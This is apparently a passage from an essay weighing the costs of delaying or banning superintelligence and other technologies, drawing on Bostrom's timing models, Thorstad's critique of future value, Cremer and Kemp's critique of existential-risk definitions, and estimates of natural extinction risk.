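In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the largest claim about what living people could lose. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

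In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

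That figure depends on what the technology would do for people. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If it made life 10 per cent better but not longer, the limit would be 9 per cent. A technology that did nothing for anyone, such as mirror bacteria, would not be worth any risk. So someone who cares only about living people could favour developing one invention quickly and banning another.

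Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. And because life expectancy is an average, it would rise if 97 per cent of people died and the rest lived for 1,400 years.

In a more realistic version, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's equations, waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but over 2 per cent of the people who might have benefited would die during that year. If the risk started at 50 per cent, the wait would be about nine years. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, waiting would not be worthwhile even at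 a 50 per cent risk.

Fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence if doctors could slow ageing without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has a good reason to speed up ordinary medical research.

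Bostrom concludes that we should move quickly until the AI is nearly ready, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be part of a better view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

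### Who bears the cost

Delay does the most harm to people who die before it ends. The old and the sick have more reason to want a technology soon than the young and healthy, who can wait for a safer version. Some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that extra years add little. If so, the old would gain little from haste, which could take decades from the young. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people undervalue extra years only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

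Bostrom says people in poor countries can't wait longer than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the youth of the poorest populations narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it. He adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. A policy that gave priority to the worst off would therefore favour shorter delays.

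This argument assumes that new treatments would reach the poor in time. At the end of 2021, when rich countries were already giving booster shots, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any Covid vaccine. Many people also die because they lack things that already exist. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Abstaining from a new technology may therefore harm the poorest people less than it first appears, unless the technology spreads unusually fast. Regression would harm them far more, since it would take away the nets and vaccines they already have.

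The people who lose out when a technology is held back may also have no say in the decision. Under the draft AI agreement, the United States and China would decide when the halt ended, although about four-fifths of the people waiting for AI's benefits live elsewhere.

### Natural dangers

A common objection to holding technology back is that humanity would be defenceless against asteroids, supervolcanoes and new diseases. How much this matters depends on how long the restriction lasts. At the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for all natural causes, 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction within *t* years is

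1 − e^(−*t*/870,000)

The table also gives the results for their less favourable limit of 1 in 87,000.

| Period | Chance of extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance of extinction at 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.011%, or about 1 in 8,700 | 0.11% |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100,000 years | 11% | 68% |
| 1 million years | 68% | Almost 100% |

The objection is weak over a century. At the lower rate, a hundred-year halt would offset all the natural risk if it reduced the risk from technology by about 0.01 percentage points. Even Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who want faster progress, leave technology's protection against natural extinction out of their calculations, though they note that including it would strengthen their case.

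The objection is strong over a million years. Both rates in the table are upper limits, but fossils also suggest that few species last indefinitely. Studies of mammal fossils have produced estimates including 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, which would give a species a 33 or 83 per cent chance of dying out within a million years. Humans may do better than most mammals because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

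A halt at today's level would also keep the defences people already have. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Deflecting a big one would be much harder, but asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth only about once in six million years. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

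The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown. Some may have, because air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. The limits also do not cover disasters short of extinction. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people without threatening the species. Better protection against another such pandemic would be valuable mainly for saving lives, not for preventing extinction.

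### Ten million years of delay

People who care about future generations may also worry about the lives that delay would prevent. In 2003 Bostrom calculated this loss for a delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those assumptions, each second of delay would prevent over 10 trillion possible lives.

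This loss is called astronomical waste, although the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* explains that writers often use the phrase for what would be lost by never expanding.

Bostrom did not conclude that people should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction would waste everything. Suppose a spacefaring civilization would last a billion years. A delay of *D* years is worthwhile if

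reduction in existential risk > *D* / 1,000,000,000

Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify waiting ten million years. A delay of 100 years would be justified if it reduced the risk by only 0.00001 percentage points.

This is a strong argument for temporary caution, but it makes a permanent halt look terrible, since that would lose the whole billion years. Even a small chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent therefore matters a great deal. If a 100-year halt had a 1 per cent chance of never ending, it would have to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile, about 100,000 times the reduction needed if it were certain to end.

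Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026 lead to such different advice mainly because the later one includes only people who already exist. On that basis, someone might accept a 19 per cent chance of extinction to avoid further delay, whereas someone who counts everyone who could ever live would keep waiting as long as the risk was still falling noticeably.

### Whether stagnation is a catastrophe

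The same concern for the distant future underlies Bostrom's claim that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he called this outcome a "crunch", in which human life continues but people never develop into posthumans, beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. He suggested that this might happen if a religious or ecological movement formed a world government that nobody could overthrow, or if the technology proved too difficult to develop. He thought a crunch much less likely than extinction.

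Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that this definition favours a high-technology future from the start. Under it, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would consider the two outcomes equally bad.

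Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that posthuman lives would be better than ours, that we should aim for the greatest possible total well-being, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broad view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can still be correct, but they think it dangerous to rely on one to make decisions for everybody.

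Cremer and Kemp also think that researchers on existential risk too readily assume that nobody can stop technology. Many of these researchers turn straight to differential technological development, without explaining why it would be easier to control the order of many connected inventions than to ban a few. Cremer and Kemp argue that the most effective technology isn't always adopted. They say that early factory owners chose steam engines over water mills, which were more reliable and efficient, because steam engines could run in towns, where many desperate people needed work. This is good evidence that the course of technology isn't inevitable, but it is less encouraging for efforts to restrain technology, because the owners were still pursuing profit.

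The most serious charge in *Democratising Risk* is that the definition of existential risk rules out holding technology back before anyone has examined the option. The paper quotes Bostrom's remark that without technology, "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil", which he said followed from his definition.

Cremer and Kemp are right that this proves nothing about whether a halt would be bad. An opponent of a permanent halt has to explain what people would lose, and anyone judging a proposal should consider the chances of extinction and of stagnation separately instead of adding them together. But the charge fits some of the field better than the rest. Bostrom later examined restriction as one of his four responses to a vulnerable world, though he thought little of a general halt. Maas writes in his Verfassungsblog essay that people concerned with the distant future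 have generally wanted advanced AI to exist eventually, but might favour giving it up permanently if making it safe seemed astronomically unlikely.

### How much future there is to lose

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones, but he thinks others have greatly exaggerated the expected value of the future. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

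*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, close to several well-known estimates for this century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

The more dangerous the world is, the less people gain by surviving one danger, because another will probably kill them later. If the risk is 20 per cent every century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, this one plus an expected four more. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that, or five years. Bostrom calculated that the same reduction was worth ten million years of a spacefaring civilization.

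The difference arises because Bostrom's calculation assumes that a civilization that gets through the present danger will last a very long time. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, some 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent.

The future may also contain fewer people than Bostrom supposed. In a scenario he called conservative, the Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, which comes to 10 million billion lives. But if women worldwide had 1.66 children on average, as in Geruso and Spears's projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

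Thorstad's argument makes the loss from permanent stagnation look much smaller. In his simplest model nothing is lost, because later centuries would have been no better than this one. If value instead rose steadily from century to century, so that the tenth was worth ten times the first, the future at a 20 per cent risk would be worth 20 present centuries, and stagnation would reduce that to four.

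The same argument also weakens the case for very long delays. It lowers the value of the future those delays are meant to protect, so the health and income of people alive today count for relatively more.

Thorstad's figures would be much higher if the danger were temporary. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then fell permanently to 0.01 per cent, the future would be worth about 6,400 centuries. Thorstad finds little support for this "time of perils" hypothesis. But someone who gave this version of it even a 1 in 10 chance should value the future at about 640 centuries, far more than the four in his simple model. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the largest figures, but not to treat the distant future as nearly worthless.

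### Permanent and temporary losses

The table compares what different restrictions would give up, assuming that people obey them and that temporary ones really end.

| Restriction | Loss to people alive now | Loss of protection from nature | Loss to the long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on mirror bacteria | Almost none, if work on mirror molecules continues | None | Almost none |
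| Pause of ten years in advanced AI | Possibly large for those who die waiting | Negligible | Very small |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI | Possibly very large | Small for thousands of years | Possibly most of it, by Bostrom's standards |
| General halt for a century | Large | At most about a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction | Very small |
| Permanent general halt | Large, and later generations lose more | Probably fatal in the end | Nearly all of it for Bostrom, but perhaps little for someone content with a modest society |

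A pause might become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares the decision to launch superintelligence to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off a little longer. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will suit them. By then, a new group of healthy people will be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

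Competition would normally keep a halt from becoming permanent, since somebody would go ahead. A pause by the leading developer alone is unlikely to last forever, because it loses its purpose as soon as a rival catches up. A strict international ban removes that competition, so the enforcement that makes the ban effective also makes it harder to end. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a global ban with no time limit, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.
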